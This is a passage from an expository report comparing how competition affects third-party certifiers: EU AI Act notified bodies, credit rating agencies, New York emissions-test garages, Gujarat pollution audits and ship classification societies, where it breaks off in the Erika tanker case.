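| Other high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | The developer |
| General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots | No notified body; the Commission supervises the developers |

A developer of a biometric system can choose any notified body licensed for the work, as a device manufacturer can. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place, and the developer has no choice of certifier. The most capable AI models do not need a notified body unless a company builds them into a product or system that needs one.

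The EU has struggled to get this system ready. The European Commission found delays in designating notified bodies and a lack of official standards. These problems could have kept biometric systems off the market, because a developer with no standard to apply must use a notified body, and there might not have been one. Team-NB complained in *Artificial intelligance council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that almost two years for setting up national designation procedures had passed "largely unused", so probably few or no bodies had been designated by then.

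The EU postponed the rules instead. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)), six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into products have until 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026)).

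The delay may not be long enough for medical devices. The Commission's December proposal would have taken them out of the AI Act's high-risk rules (Medical Device Network), but the July law kept them in. Team-NB warns that the existing notified bodies for devices may need a new designation under the Act. If so, the EU would again be relicensing its certifiers just as manufacturers needed them. The first round under the MDR took about three years to license 11 bodies.

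## Credit rating agencies and the arrival of a third large rival

Two agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's, have long dominated credit rating. S&P grades borrowers from AAA down to D, which is for those in default. Bonds graded BBB− or better are "investment grade", and the rest are "junk". Moody's has an equivalent scale.

A bond's issuer usually pays for its rating, and investors can read it for free. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425 per cent of the value of most bonds, or about $212,500 on a $500 million bond, according to Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011). Banks and insurers must hold more capital against lower-rated bonds, and some institutions are not allowed to buy junk bonds.

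Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s cheap photocopying made it easy to share them without paying. S&P began charging issuers in 1974, when Moody's was already doing so. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017) summarises a study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the change and rose to about the same level afterwards. They rose most for weaker bonds and for large, frequent issuers. Moody's was S&P's benchmark in both periods, so charging issuers probably made S&P more generous without any new rival.

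Credit ratings are a better test of competition among certifiers than hospital inspections or electrical certificates, because an agency publishes its grade in advance and the borrower later defaults or doesn't.

### Fitch's growth and the two older agencies

Fitch dates from 1913, but it was a minor agency until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It then grew partly by merging with or buying other agencies. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its share rose from 8 to 28 per cent in construction, but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air, water and road transport.

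Becker and Milbourn used this unevenness to study how S&P and Moody's responded. They compared the two agencies' ratings from 1995 to 2006 across industries where Fitch had grown by different amounts, allowing for changes that affected every industry in a given year and for lasting differences between industries.

When Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), S&P's ratings were higher by the equivalent of raising one firm in five by one step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm with itself over time and controlled for changes in its accounts, the effect fell to one firm in nine. It was stronger among heavily indebted firms, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

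Ratings also became less informative. The link between a bond's rating and the interest rate investors demanded was about a third weaker where Fitch's market share was high than where it was low. The table below shows the best-known result, which concerns defaults within three years. Its last two columns follow from Becker and Milbourn's published coefficients.

| Fitch's share of ratings | Junk firms' risk of default, relative to investment-grade firms | Junk firms defaulting | Investment-grade firms defaulting |
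|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (low) | 7.7 times | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 23% (median) | 4.7 times | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 31% (high) | 2.2 times | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The first column of results suggests that ratings lost most of their power to separate safe firms from risky ones. But much of the change comes from junk firms defaulting less often. Lenient ratings would have the opposite effect, because moving the best junk firms up to investment grade would leave a riskier group behind. The calculation does not control for the year, and Fitch's share was highest in the later years, so the fall in junk defaults may partly reflect a period in which fewer risky firms failed.

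When Becker and Milbourn controlled for the year, the industry and firms' accounts, the power of ratings to predict default still fell by almost two-thirds between low and high Fitch shares. When they let that power vary by year and industry independently of Fitch's share, the estimated effect of Fitch roughly halved and was only weakly significant. The sample contained fewer than 200 defaults, too few to estimate the effect precisely.

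Becker and Milbourn argue that ratings were higher because losing future business to Fitch made S&P and Moody's care less about their reputations, as in Strausz's model. Certificate shopping cannot explain the higher ratings. S&P and Moody's rated practically every American corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid, so a company could not hide a poor grade given by either. Some disappointed companies do seem to have gone to Fitch for another opinion, since bonds with a Fitch rating tended to have lower grades from the other two.

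One difficulty with this explanation is that the agencies were becoming much richer. Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007. Becker and Milbourn reply that the growth came mostly from rating complex securities, and that Moody's would have earned even more without Fitch.

### The dispute over cause

Fitch chose where to expand, so some other feature of an industry could have both attracted Fitch and raised the industry's ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster in industries where companies were borrowing more or earning higher profits. They also predicted Fitch's share in each industry from its 1995 level, since Fitch tended to grow fastest where it had started small. The predicted shares gave larger effects, but the estimates varied so much that Becker and Milbourn advised against relying on the size of the effects.

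Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved industry effects. For example, companies in one industry might sign long contracts that make their income steadier, which their accounts don't yet show. S&P and Moody's might justifiably raise those companies' ratings while Fitch gains clients in the industry for unrelated reasons. A researcher who overlooked the contracts would wrongly attribute the higher ratings to competition. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for permanent differences between industries, so the dispute is about how well they controlled for differences that change over time.

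The reply weakens the case that competition inflated ratings, but it doesn't settle whether ratings became less accurate. An agency could keep the same number of firms in each grade but put the wrong firms there. The 2017 review, which Bae co-wrote, calls the effect of competition on corporate ratings an open question.

*Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (Hung, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) studied 27 developed markets rather than relying on American industries. It found that S&P's standards became much tougher between 1994 and 2016. After allowing for firms' finances and economic conditions, ratings fell by 2.6 steps in the United States and 4.3 elsewhere. Any loosening caused by Fitch was therefore relative to this general tightening.

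They also found that ratings were stricter where S&P had a larger share of the market. A one-standard-deviation rise in its share was associated with ratings about 0.6 of a step lower in the United States and 1.3 steps lower elsewhere. As a further test, they looked at Japan, where a local agency, the Japan Credit Rating Agency (JCR), won recognition from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2007. S&P's ratings of Japanese firms then rose compared with its ratings of firms elsewhere in the region. But according to a summary by two of the researchers' university (HKUST, 2023), JCR's share was about 70 per cent when it gained recognition and 60 per cent afterwards, so it is unclear whether JCR was taking business from S&P.

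Stricter ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Hung and colleagues found that ratings fell without a matching rise in defaults, and that firms rated lower than their finances predicted later borrowed less. A dominant agency that fears blame for missing a default may rate sound companies too low.

### Why a new rival was stricter with insurers

Rating agencies also assess insurance companies' ability to pay claims. For decades, A.M. Best issued almost all of these ratings. S&P entered in the late 1980s and raised the number of property and liability insurers with its full ratings from 25 in 1992 to over 250 by the end of the decade. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) studied the effects of S&P's entry in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*.

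Their theory starts from the fact that each grade covers insurers of different quality. The safest insurers in a grade look no better than the weakest, so they would pay for a second rating that sets them apart. A rating from a lenient newcomer would not do this, so S&P could attract the best insurers in each of A.M. Best's grades by setting a higher standard for a similar grade.

To test this, Doherty and colleagues estimated every insurer's chance of failing within a year from its financial statements, using 217 observations of insurers that failed and over 24,000 of insurers that survived. From 1989 to 1998, the average insurer that asked S&P for a rating was 56 per cent less likely to fail than the average insurer rated by A.M. Best. Yet the two agencies' average grades were almost the same. When both agencies rated the same insurer, their grades matched 58 per cent of the time. S&P's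 grade was lower 38 per cent of the time and higher 4 per cent of the time.

Insurers chose whether to seek a rating from S&P, and those expecting a good one were more likely to seek it. After correcting for that, Doherty and colleagues estimated that S&P's standard was 0.43 of a grade higher than A.M. Best's. By 2000 S&P's clients were no longer noticeably safer than A.M. Best's, as one would expect if a newcomer signs up the best customers first and ordinary ones later.

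A.M. Best seems to have responded to S&P by rating insurers in more detail. In 1992 it split its A+ grade into A++ and A+, and its B+ grade into B++ and B+. Insurers in the new top grade had an average failure risk of 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.27 per cent for those left in A+. This fits Lizzeri's argument that a monopoly certifier reveals too little, although the timing alone doesn't prove that S&P caused the change.

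Several differences could explain why competition worked better here than in bonds:

- No regulation requires insurers to have a rating, so a lenient one has little value unless customers believe it.
- Corporate customers do look. Brokers often won't recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rates below A−.
- The market went from one agency to two, whereas Fitch was the third in a market that already had two.
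- S&P arrived with a reputation from rating bonds, which it could damage by being lax.

A private agency can be stricter than the public regulator. Basten and Kartasheva (2025), in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, found that A.M. Best's assessments of insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes were stricter than those under US capital rules.

The kind of newcomer matters in other markets too. Xia, as described by Bae, Driss and Roberts, found that S&P's ratings of a company became lower and more responsive to market measures of risk after Egan-Jones, a small agency that investors pay, began rating it. By contrast, DBRS, a smaller Canadian agency that competes with the big three, gave Canadian companies more favourable ratings where that competition was stronger. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's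 ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share and lower after DBRS did.

### Two top grades for the same security

Ratings failed worst on collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans, bonds or mortgage securities and divides the income into slices called tranches. The lowest tranches take the first losses, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if the pool is risky. By June 2009, S&P had downgraded 90 per cent of the CDO tranches from 2005 to 2007 that it had rated AAA, and 80 per cent had fallen to junk.

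Unlike ordinary corporate issuers, the investment banks that put CDOs together could shop for ratings. They saw an agency's preliminary view and could pay a small fee to keep it from the public if they disliked it. A former Moody's manager told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that "the banker could easily take their business to another" agency. Ratings would be inflated whether banks shopped among honest agencies or agencies competed by bending their standards to win business. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) call the second practice "catering" and found a way to distinguish it from shopping.

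If agencies had kept to their standards, a CDO with two AAA ratings should have been safer than one with a single AAA rating, because it had passed two tests. Investors believed it was safer, and issuers of CDOs with only one rating had to pay about 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points more in interest. A second rating was therefore worth roughly $1.5 million on a typical deal and cost about $500,000.

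Investors were wrong, however. Among 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, the odds of a formal default were only about a third as high for deals with one rating as for deals with two, even after Griffin and colleagues allowed for the interest rate investors demanded. This comparison is suggestive at best, because only 11 per cent of deals had a single rating and they may have differed in other ways.

Stronger evidence comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' detailed assumptions. Moody's and S&P disagreed by an average of 30 per cent about how likely the underlying assets were to default, and by 57 per cent about how likely they were to default together. Under a common model, these disagreements implied that the share of a CDO rated AAA should differ by about 10 per cent, yet the agencies typically gave AAA to exactly the same amount.

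The agencies did so by departing from their own models. When Moody's model allowed an AAA portion 10 per cent larger than S&P's did, S&P approved 7 per cent more than its own model supported. When S&P's assumptions were more generous, Moody's raised its AAA portion by 3.5 per cent. Each agency had fixed its criteria before seeing the deal, so the gap between their models did not reflect a judgement about that deal's special merits.

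Larger adjustments beyond an agency's model predicted larger downgrades. If agencies had made these adjustments for a good reason, such as information the model left out, the adjusted CDOs should have done well. The agency that had originally seen more risk in a CDO also tended to downgrade it further, as if returning to its first opinion. This is good evidence of a race to laxity, since it compares two certifiers' private assessments of the same product with what they published.

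Competition was not the only cause of the failure. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), blame overreliance on statistical models that took too little account of how a downturn makes many borrowers default at once. If both agencies made that mistake, removing one would not have corrected it. They also found that securities rated only by S&P were more likely to be downgraded, which is more consistent with shopping than with catering. Griffin and colleagues point out that this study examined securities inside CDOs rather than the CDOs themselves, and that its data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

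### When a grade has legal force

Regulators made ratings valuable for reasons unrelated to their accuracy, because many investment rules count only ratings from agencies the SEC recognises. When DBRS gained recognition in 2003, Kisgen and Strahan found that borrowing costs fell for companies that DBRS had rated higher than Moody's and S&P, especially near the line between junk and investment grade. Companies with the same or a lower DBRS rating gained nothing. DBRS had not learned anything new about these companies, so the benefit came from the legal status of its ratings.

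Fitch had a similar role as a tiebreaker. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann found that adding a Fitch rating generally did not lower a company's interest rate unless the Moody's and S&P ratings fell on opposite sides of the investment-grade line and Fitch put the bond on the better side. In that case, the rate fell by about 0.4 percentage points. Private rules also made Fitch a tiebreaker. Until July 2005, the bond indexes of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, used the lower of the Moody's and S&P ratings to decide whether a bond was junk. They then switched to the middle rating of three, so a favorable Fitch rating could move a bond out of the junk category.

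This makes ratings a useful warning for any scheme in which the law treats all certificates as equal, but an imperfect comparison for certifiers whose findings customers are free to ignore. Ratings are also unusual because default records eventually reveal lax ones, though many bonds are first rated ten or even twenty years before they fall due. In a field without such records, competition could do the same damage and researchers might never detect it.

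### Assigned raters and other remedies

In the debate on the Dodd–Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, the Senate backed a public board that would choose which agency gave a new structured security, such as a CDO, its first rating. Issuers would still have paid for the rating, but they could not have picked a lenient agency or threatened to leave a strict one. The negotiators who merged the Senate and House bills dropped the board and told the SEC to study the idea instead. Opponents argued that agencies sure of getting work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might treat a rating from an assigned agency as government-approved.

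The first objection has some force, since the same problem arises with flat fees in Bolton and colleagues' model. A board could address it by sending more work to agencies with better records, but for new kinds of security those records would take years to build. The SEC published its study of assigned ratings in December 2012, and Griffin and colleagues wrote a few months later that some observers expected little reform. Researchers have since learned more about assignment from pollution audits, which the next section covers.

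The Act instead relied largely on disclosure and on reducing the legal role of ratings. Disclosing every agency an issuer approached would not have revealed the catering on CDOs, because investors would have seen that both agencies had rated them AAA. Griffin and colleagues recommend that agencies publish their assumptions, their fees and every departure from their models, which would have exposed the adjustments described above.

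The Act also told the SEC to remove ratings requirements from its rules. Removing them reduces the reward for a lenient grade, but Kurlat and Veldkamp (2011), in *De-regulating Markets for Financial Information*, warn that the market may then produce too little information. Issuers may not pay for ratings if they expect investors to buy them, and investors may not buy them if they can infer from prices what others have learned.

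The European Union requires issuers to change agencies only for re-securitisations, which are securities built out of other pooled securities. After a fixed number of years, an agency must stop rating new re-securitisations backed by the same originator's assets. The European Commission originally wanted rotation for a much wider range of ratings. Some evidence supports rotation. Mählmann found that a company that had been with an agency for 11 years was rated about 0.6 of a step higher than a similar company in its first year, without being any safer. But rotation also takes away future income that an agency would otherwise risk losing if investors caught it being lax.

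EU law also requires issuers of structured securities to buy two ratings. Bolton and colleagues' model has a similar remedy, but it assumes only two agencies, so the issuer must use both. An issuer that can pick any two from a longer list can still avoid the strictest, and CDOs show that a second AAA rating may add nothing to the first.

Another EU rule asks issuers that hire two or more agencies to consider one with no more than 10 per cent of the market. This helps newcomers, but the Canadian evidence on DBRS suggests that small agencies may compete by giving generous ratings. Gilmore (2025), in *Insurers and private credit*, reports a similar concern that the smaller agencies rating private credit (loans that investment funds make directly to companies) for insurers may be understating the risk.

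## Vehicle emissions tests and factory pollution audits

Years can pass before a default shows that a credit rating was too generous. Pollution is easier to check because researchers can measure the same chimney again within days, or compare thousands of similar cars tested at different garages. Two studies that used these methods are probably the cleanest measurements of lax certification. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied private garages that compete to test cars in New York State. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment in India that took the choice of auditor away from factories.

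### Emissions tests in New York State

New York licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test vehicle emissions. The state sets the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage earns the same fee whether the car passes or fails.

Future repairs matter much more to a garage than the test fee. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee could expect to spend over $2,200 a year on servicing and repairs, and garages typically keep about half of that as gross profit, so a loyal customer could be worth up to $1,100 a year. Bennett and colleagues found that owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The owner of a failed car can also take it elsewhere for the repairs and the retest.

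For cars built since 1996, the inspector reads data from the car's computer. A car fails if the computer has detected a fault or if too many of its self-checks are incomplete. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes just before the test, sometimes by disconnecting the battery. This also resets the self-checks, which the car completes only after a lot of driving. Cars from 2000 or earlier can pass with two incomplete checks, but newer cars can pass with only one, so the trick works better on older cars.

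Bennett and colleagues obtained the results of all 28 million of these tests from 2007 to 2010, at 11,423 garages. Nobody had retested the cars, so the researchers inferred leniency from pass rates. They checked whether pass rates depended on the number of other garages within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks). They controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the area. Cars also differ in ways the data don't show, but those differences should largely average out over a garage's many customers.

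On average, 93 per cent of cars passed. Each extra garage nearby raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, which cut failures per 1,000 cars by about one, from about 70. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth. Competition also seems to have made strict garages rarer. Of the garages that never had a rival nearby, 10.9 per cent were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1 per cent of the others.

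Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have failed over the four years if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles. That is only 2 per cent of the roughly two million failures recorded. Earlier studies of an older exhaust test estimated that between 20 and 50 per cent of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. If the newer test is even roughly as easy to cheat on, nearby rivals explain only a small part of the leniency. The 39,000 figure is probably too low, though, because a garage with no rival within 0.2 miles can still lose customers to garages farther away.

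### Whether rivals caused the extra passes

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that competition caused the higher pass rates, because garages choose where to open. They mostly compared garages in different places rather than the same garage before and after a rival arrived. Owners who live near clusters of garages might look after their cars better, or mechanics might learn tricks from nearby garages. To test such explanations, they looked at groups of cars and garages for which competition should matter more or less. The table shows the estimates, some of which combine two of their published coefficients.

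| Group | Change in pass rate per extra garage nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.09 |
| Cars from 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | 0.00 |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| Fleet garages | −0.82 |

The 442 fleet garages belong to city governments, universities, utilities and similar bodies and test only their owners' vehicles. They could learn tricks from their neighbours like any other garage, but they have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby and, if anything, fell.

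The comparison by age of car is the best evidence of cheating. The effect of competition disappeared for newer cars, on which erasing the codes is least useful. If cars near clusters of garages were simply in better condition, or local mechanics were better at repairing them, newer cars should have benefited too. The comparison also suggests a cheap remedy, since allowing one fewer incomplete check seems to have removed the effect without changing who chose or paid the garage. But mechanics have other tricks, such as plugging the equipment into a different car of the same make and model. Inspectors in Atlanta used that method to pass 1,400 cars in five months.

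Luxury cars provide a further check because their owners are less likely than other drivers to switch to a nearby garage, so a garage has less to gain from passing these cars improperly.

New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. They couldn't attract customers with low prices, and 40 per cent of them stopped testing within a year. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead the "race to the bottom". That seems too strong, because their estimates also show that a new garage with no rivals nearby had a pass rate about one percentage point lower than an established one. New garages would be more lenient than established ones only with five or more rivals nearby, and only about 6 per cent of garages had that many.

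Another possibility is that a garage without rivals has long queues, so its mechanics have no time to help cars pass. Bennett and colleagues reply that erasing codes takes little time, and that pass rates kept rising well after the first rival.

New York supervised its garages. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Garages therefore faced a small risk of punishment, under 2 per cent a year.

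Competition can also discourage misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes a study in which firms did worse in their markets after misconduct, but the effect was significant only for firms under competitive pressure. This deterrent depends on customers disliking the misconduct, but the owner of a polluting car usually wants the false pass. A theoretical paper by Thanassoulis (2022) shows that a market with many small firms need not be prone to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche. New York's garages had little room to find a niche in testing because the state fixed both the price and the test.

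### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the supervisor, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The system had several safeguards on paper. The Board recertified auditors every two years, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. No audit firm could keep the same client for more than three years in a row, so Gujarat already had the kind of rotation that the European Union requires for some credit ratings.

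Low prices were a sign that the safeguards weren't working. Plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported. The Board thought the reports unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), manufacturers complained that the programme was useless because the Board never acted on the reports. In 2010 the state's High Court ruled against the manufacturers and ordered the Board to ensure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives".

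Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to test a new system on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
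- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, whatever it found.
- Engineering colleges, which were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

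The researchers raised the money for the pool, so the experiment did not test a fund that plants pay into. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. They said that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found 59 per cent of plants above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant meeting the limit.

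Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were, so some may have run their cleaning equipment only on audit days. That could explain part of the gap, but not why the colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors did. Duflo and colleagues think it was cheaper for auditors to report a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

### Results of the new system

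Under the new system, the share of false passes fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. The drop did not come from better auditors joining the experiment. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, firms working under both reported a pollutant as within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them.

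The new system did not make auditors completely honest. About 39 per cent of their particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings at the same group of plants.

About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system than at control plants. The fall was concentrated in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and capping such readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

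The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The Board rarely threatened closure or cut off utilities when a plant was slightly over a limit, but it did so in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where the Board was likely to act on them.

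Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at about $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because the cost includes only some of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so it is unclear how much each part contributed to the improvement. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired, even with some backchecks. An auditor who faced no backchecks could keep the higher fee and go on inventing figures.

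There is some evidence about the individual parts of the new system, though not from random variation. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent backcheck, presumably because they realised that more might follow.

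Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results. Doing the audits properly cost about 26,000 rupees more per plant than the old practice, but average pay rose by only 21,000. An auditor that took the new fee and kept inventing readings would usually have made more money than by auditing properly, so the fear of being caught must have mattered.

New York's garages also earned a fixed fee and faced undercover inspections, but their customers could choose where to go, and garages with nearby rivals were more lenient. The two places differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but letting clients choose who inspects them seems to be a large part of the problem.

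Together, the two studies suggest that competing certifiers can be honest when the client neither chooses nor pays them. Gujarat's auditors still competed under the new system, but to satisfy the people running it instead of the plants. More auditors wanted the work than the researchers needed, and in the second year they earned more for being more accurate.

The experiment did not compare several auditors with one. A single auditor subject to the same backchecks might have done equally well. Duflo and colleagues think auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, because reputation matters more there. But they also think recent American history shows that concentration is not enough without supervision. Bennett and colleagues are more sympathetic to monopoly, suggesting that policymakers might prefer high prices and little corruption to competition that rewards cheating. They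 also mention stronger enforcement and better testing technology as alternatives.

### What assignment costs

Random assignment makes it harder for a certifier to learn about a particular client. This mattered little in Gujarat, where most plants were textile factories and the auditors measured a standard list of pollutants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where learning about a client takes a lot of work, as with a company's accounts. Some proposals for AI developers include similar remedies, and longer assignments would be worth considering there too. The supervisor could also limit the random choice to certifiers with the right expertise, but in a small specialist field that might leave only one or two.

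Clients may also get worse service from a certifier they can't leave, because it has less reason to be prompt. New York and other states justified private emissions testing partly by its convenience and lower costs, and a garage that is slow or rude loses customers. Backchecks of pollution readings would not reveal poor service, so a supervisor would also have to measure delays and complaints.

Somebody also has to set the fee, which could bring back invented readings if it is too low and waste plants' money if it is too high. In Gujarat the fixed fee was almost twice the average market price of 24,000 rupees, which had been too low to pay for real work. Plants also lose the chance to pay more for a better auditor. In a separate article, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices even under the old system.

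The greatest risk may be corruption of whoever assigns the auditors. The researchers made the assignments during the experiment and had no reason to favour any plant, but an official with the same power could take bribes to assign lenient auditors, or send strict ones to plants that refused to pay. Plants can also still offer their assigned auditors cash, even though they can no longer promise future business. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might fade if the colleges that carry out backchecks began to collude with auditors, and the two-year experiment was too short to test this.

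### Adoption in Gujarat and across India

Gujarat's Pollution Control Board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015, according to 3ie, the non-profit that supported the study. The Board now assigns auditors to plants at random across the state, sets their fees in advance and has academic experts recheck their work. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network that Duflo and colleagues belong to, reports that plants pay a fixed fee and that software makes the assignments, so neither officials nor auditors can influence them. This reduces the risk of corrupt assignments, as long as nobody tampers with the software or the list of eligible auditors.

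Neither organisation mentions accuracy bonuses when describing the statewide scheme, although the bonuses have the clearest separate evidence. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* also says Gujarat adopted only part of what the researchers tested. There seems to be no published study of whether the statewide scheme has kept false passes low. Both organisations have an interest in presenting the reform as a success, and its adoption does not show that it works without researchers running it.

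Conditions in Gujarat were also unusually favourable for the reform. 3ie points to the courts' long involvement in pollution control there, pressure from citizens, and agreement among industry, auditors and officials that the old system had failed. Elsewhere, certifiers and clients who benefit from an existing system may resist change.

India's 2018 clean air programme encouraged other states to copy Gujarat, and in August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits. Rule 13 requires auditors to be assigned at random, and another rule bars them from checking their own work. But the rules also allow audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the firm whose project is being audited), and it is unclear how this fits with random assignment.

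*The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, criticises the limited transparency of audit findings. If findings stay private, residents near a plant cannot compare an auditor's report with what they see and smell.

In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, presented the audits as a way to curb illegal mining and improve compliance (*Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026)). The 2025 rules leave the size of the audit fee and how it is paid to government guidelines. These guidelines matter because Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment is not enough if the fee does not cover the cost of a real audit.

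## Ship classification societies

Gujarat reduced false passes by no longer letting plants choose their auditors. In shipping, owners choose and pay their certifiers and can switch to others, so the industry relies on rules about switching and on published results.

Classification societies are the certifiers in shipping. A society writes technical rules for building ships, checks each ship against them during construction, and surveys it at intervals throughout its working life. A ship that passes is "in class". When a surveyor finds a fault, the society can impose a *condition of class*, a repair or further survey that the owner must complete by a set date to keep the certificate.

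Insurers, lenders and charterers (the companies that hire ships) rely on these certificates, according to IACS's *Class societies in a nutshell* (2022), so an owner whose ship loses its class has trouble finding work for it. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake* argues that many shipping companies do nothing about safety unless they face that threat.

The societies also work for governments. The country where a ship is registered, its *flag state*, must ensure that the ship complies with international treaties on safety and pollution. Many flag states delegate the inspections, usually to the society the owner has already hired. The same private society then issues both the commercial certificate and the official one.

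The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) was founded in 1968. In early 2024 it had 11 members, which covered more than 90 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage (IMarEST 2024). It sets minimum technical requirements, and each member can adopt stricter ones. No member dominates as the Joint Commission does in American hospitals. In European and Canadian port inspections from 2023 to 2025, the six busiest societies accounted for 87 per cent of the total, and the largest, DNV, for about a quarter. DNV also runs a hospital programme that competes with the Joint Commission.

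### Class hopping and the Erika

An owner who doesn't want to pay for a repair can move the ship to another society and hope for a more lenient surveyor. The trade calls this *class hopping*. It differs from ordinary certificate shopping because the old society already knows what is wrong with the ship.

Class hopping became a political issue after the tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999 and polluted about 400 kilometres of coast with heavy fuel oil. The ship was 24 years old. According to the *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika* by CPEM, a French government commission, it had sailed under eight names and three flags, and four societies, all IACS members, had classed it.

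The ship last changed societies in 1998. Its certificate from Bureau Veritas, a French society, ran until 4 June, when a thorough survey was due. The owners had already asked the Italian society RINA to look at the ship. RINA's surveyor reported deficiencies in practically everything he examined and wanted major repairs before RINA accepted the ship. Bureau Veritas extended the certificate by a few days so that the ship could reach a repair yard in Montenegro. On 24 June the ship moved to RINA, which carried out the thorough survey that August and gave the ship its highest class.

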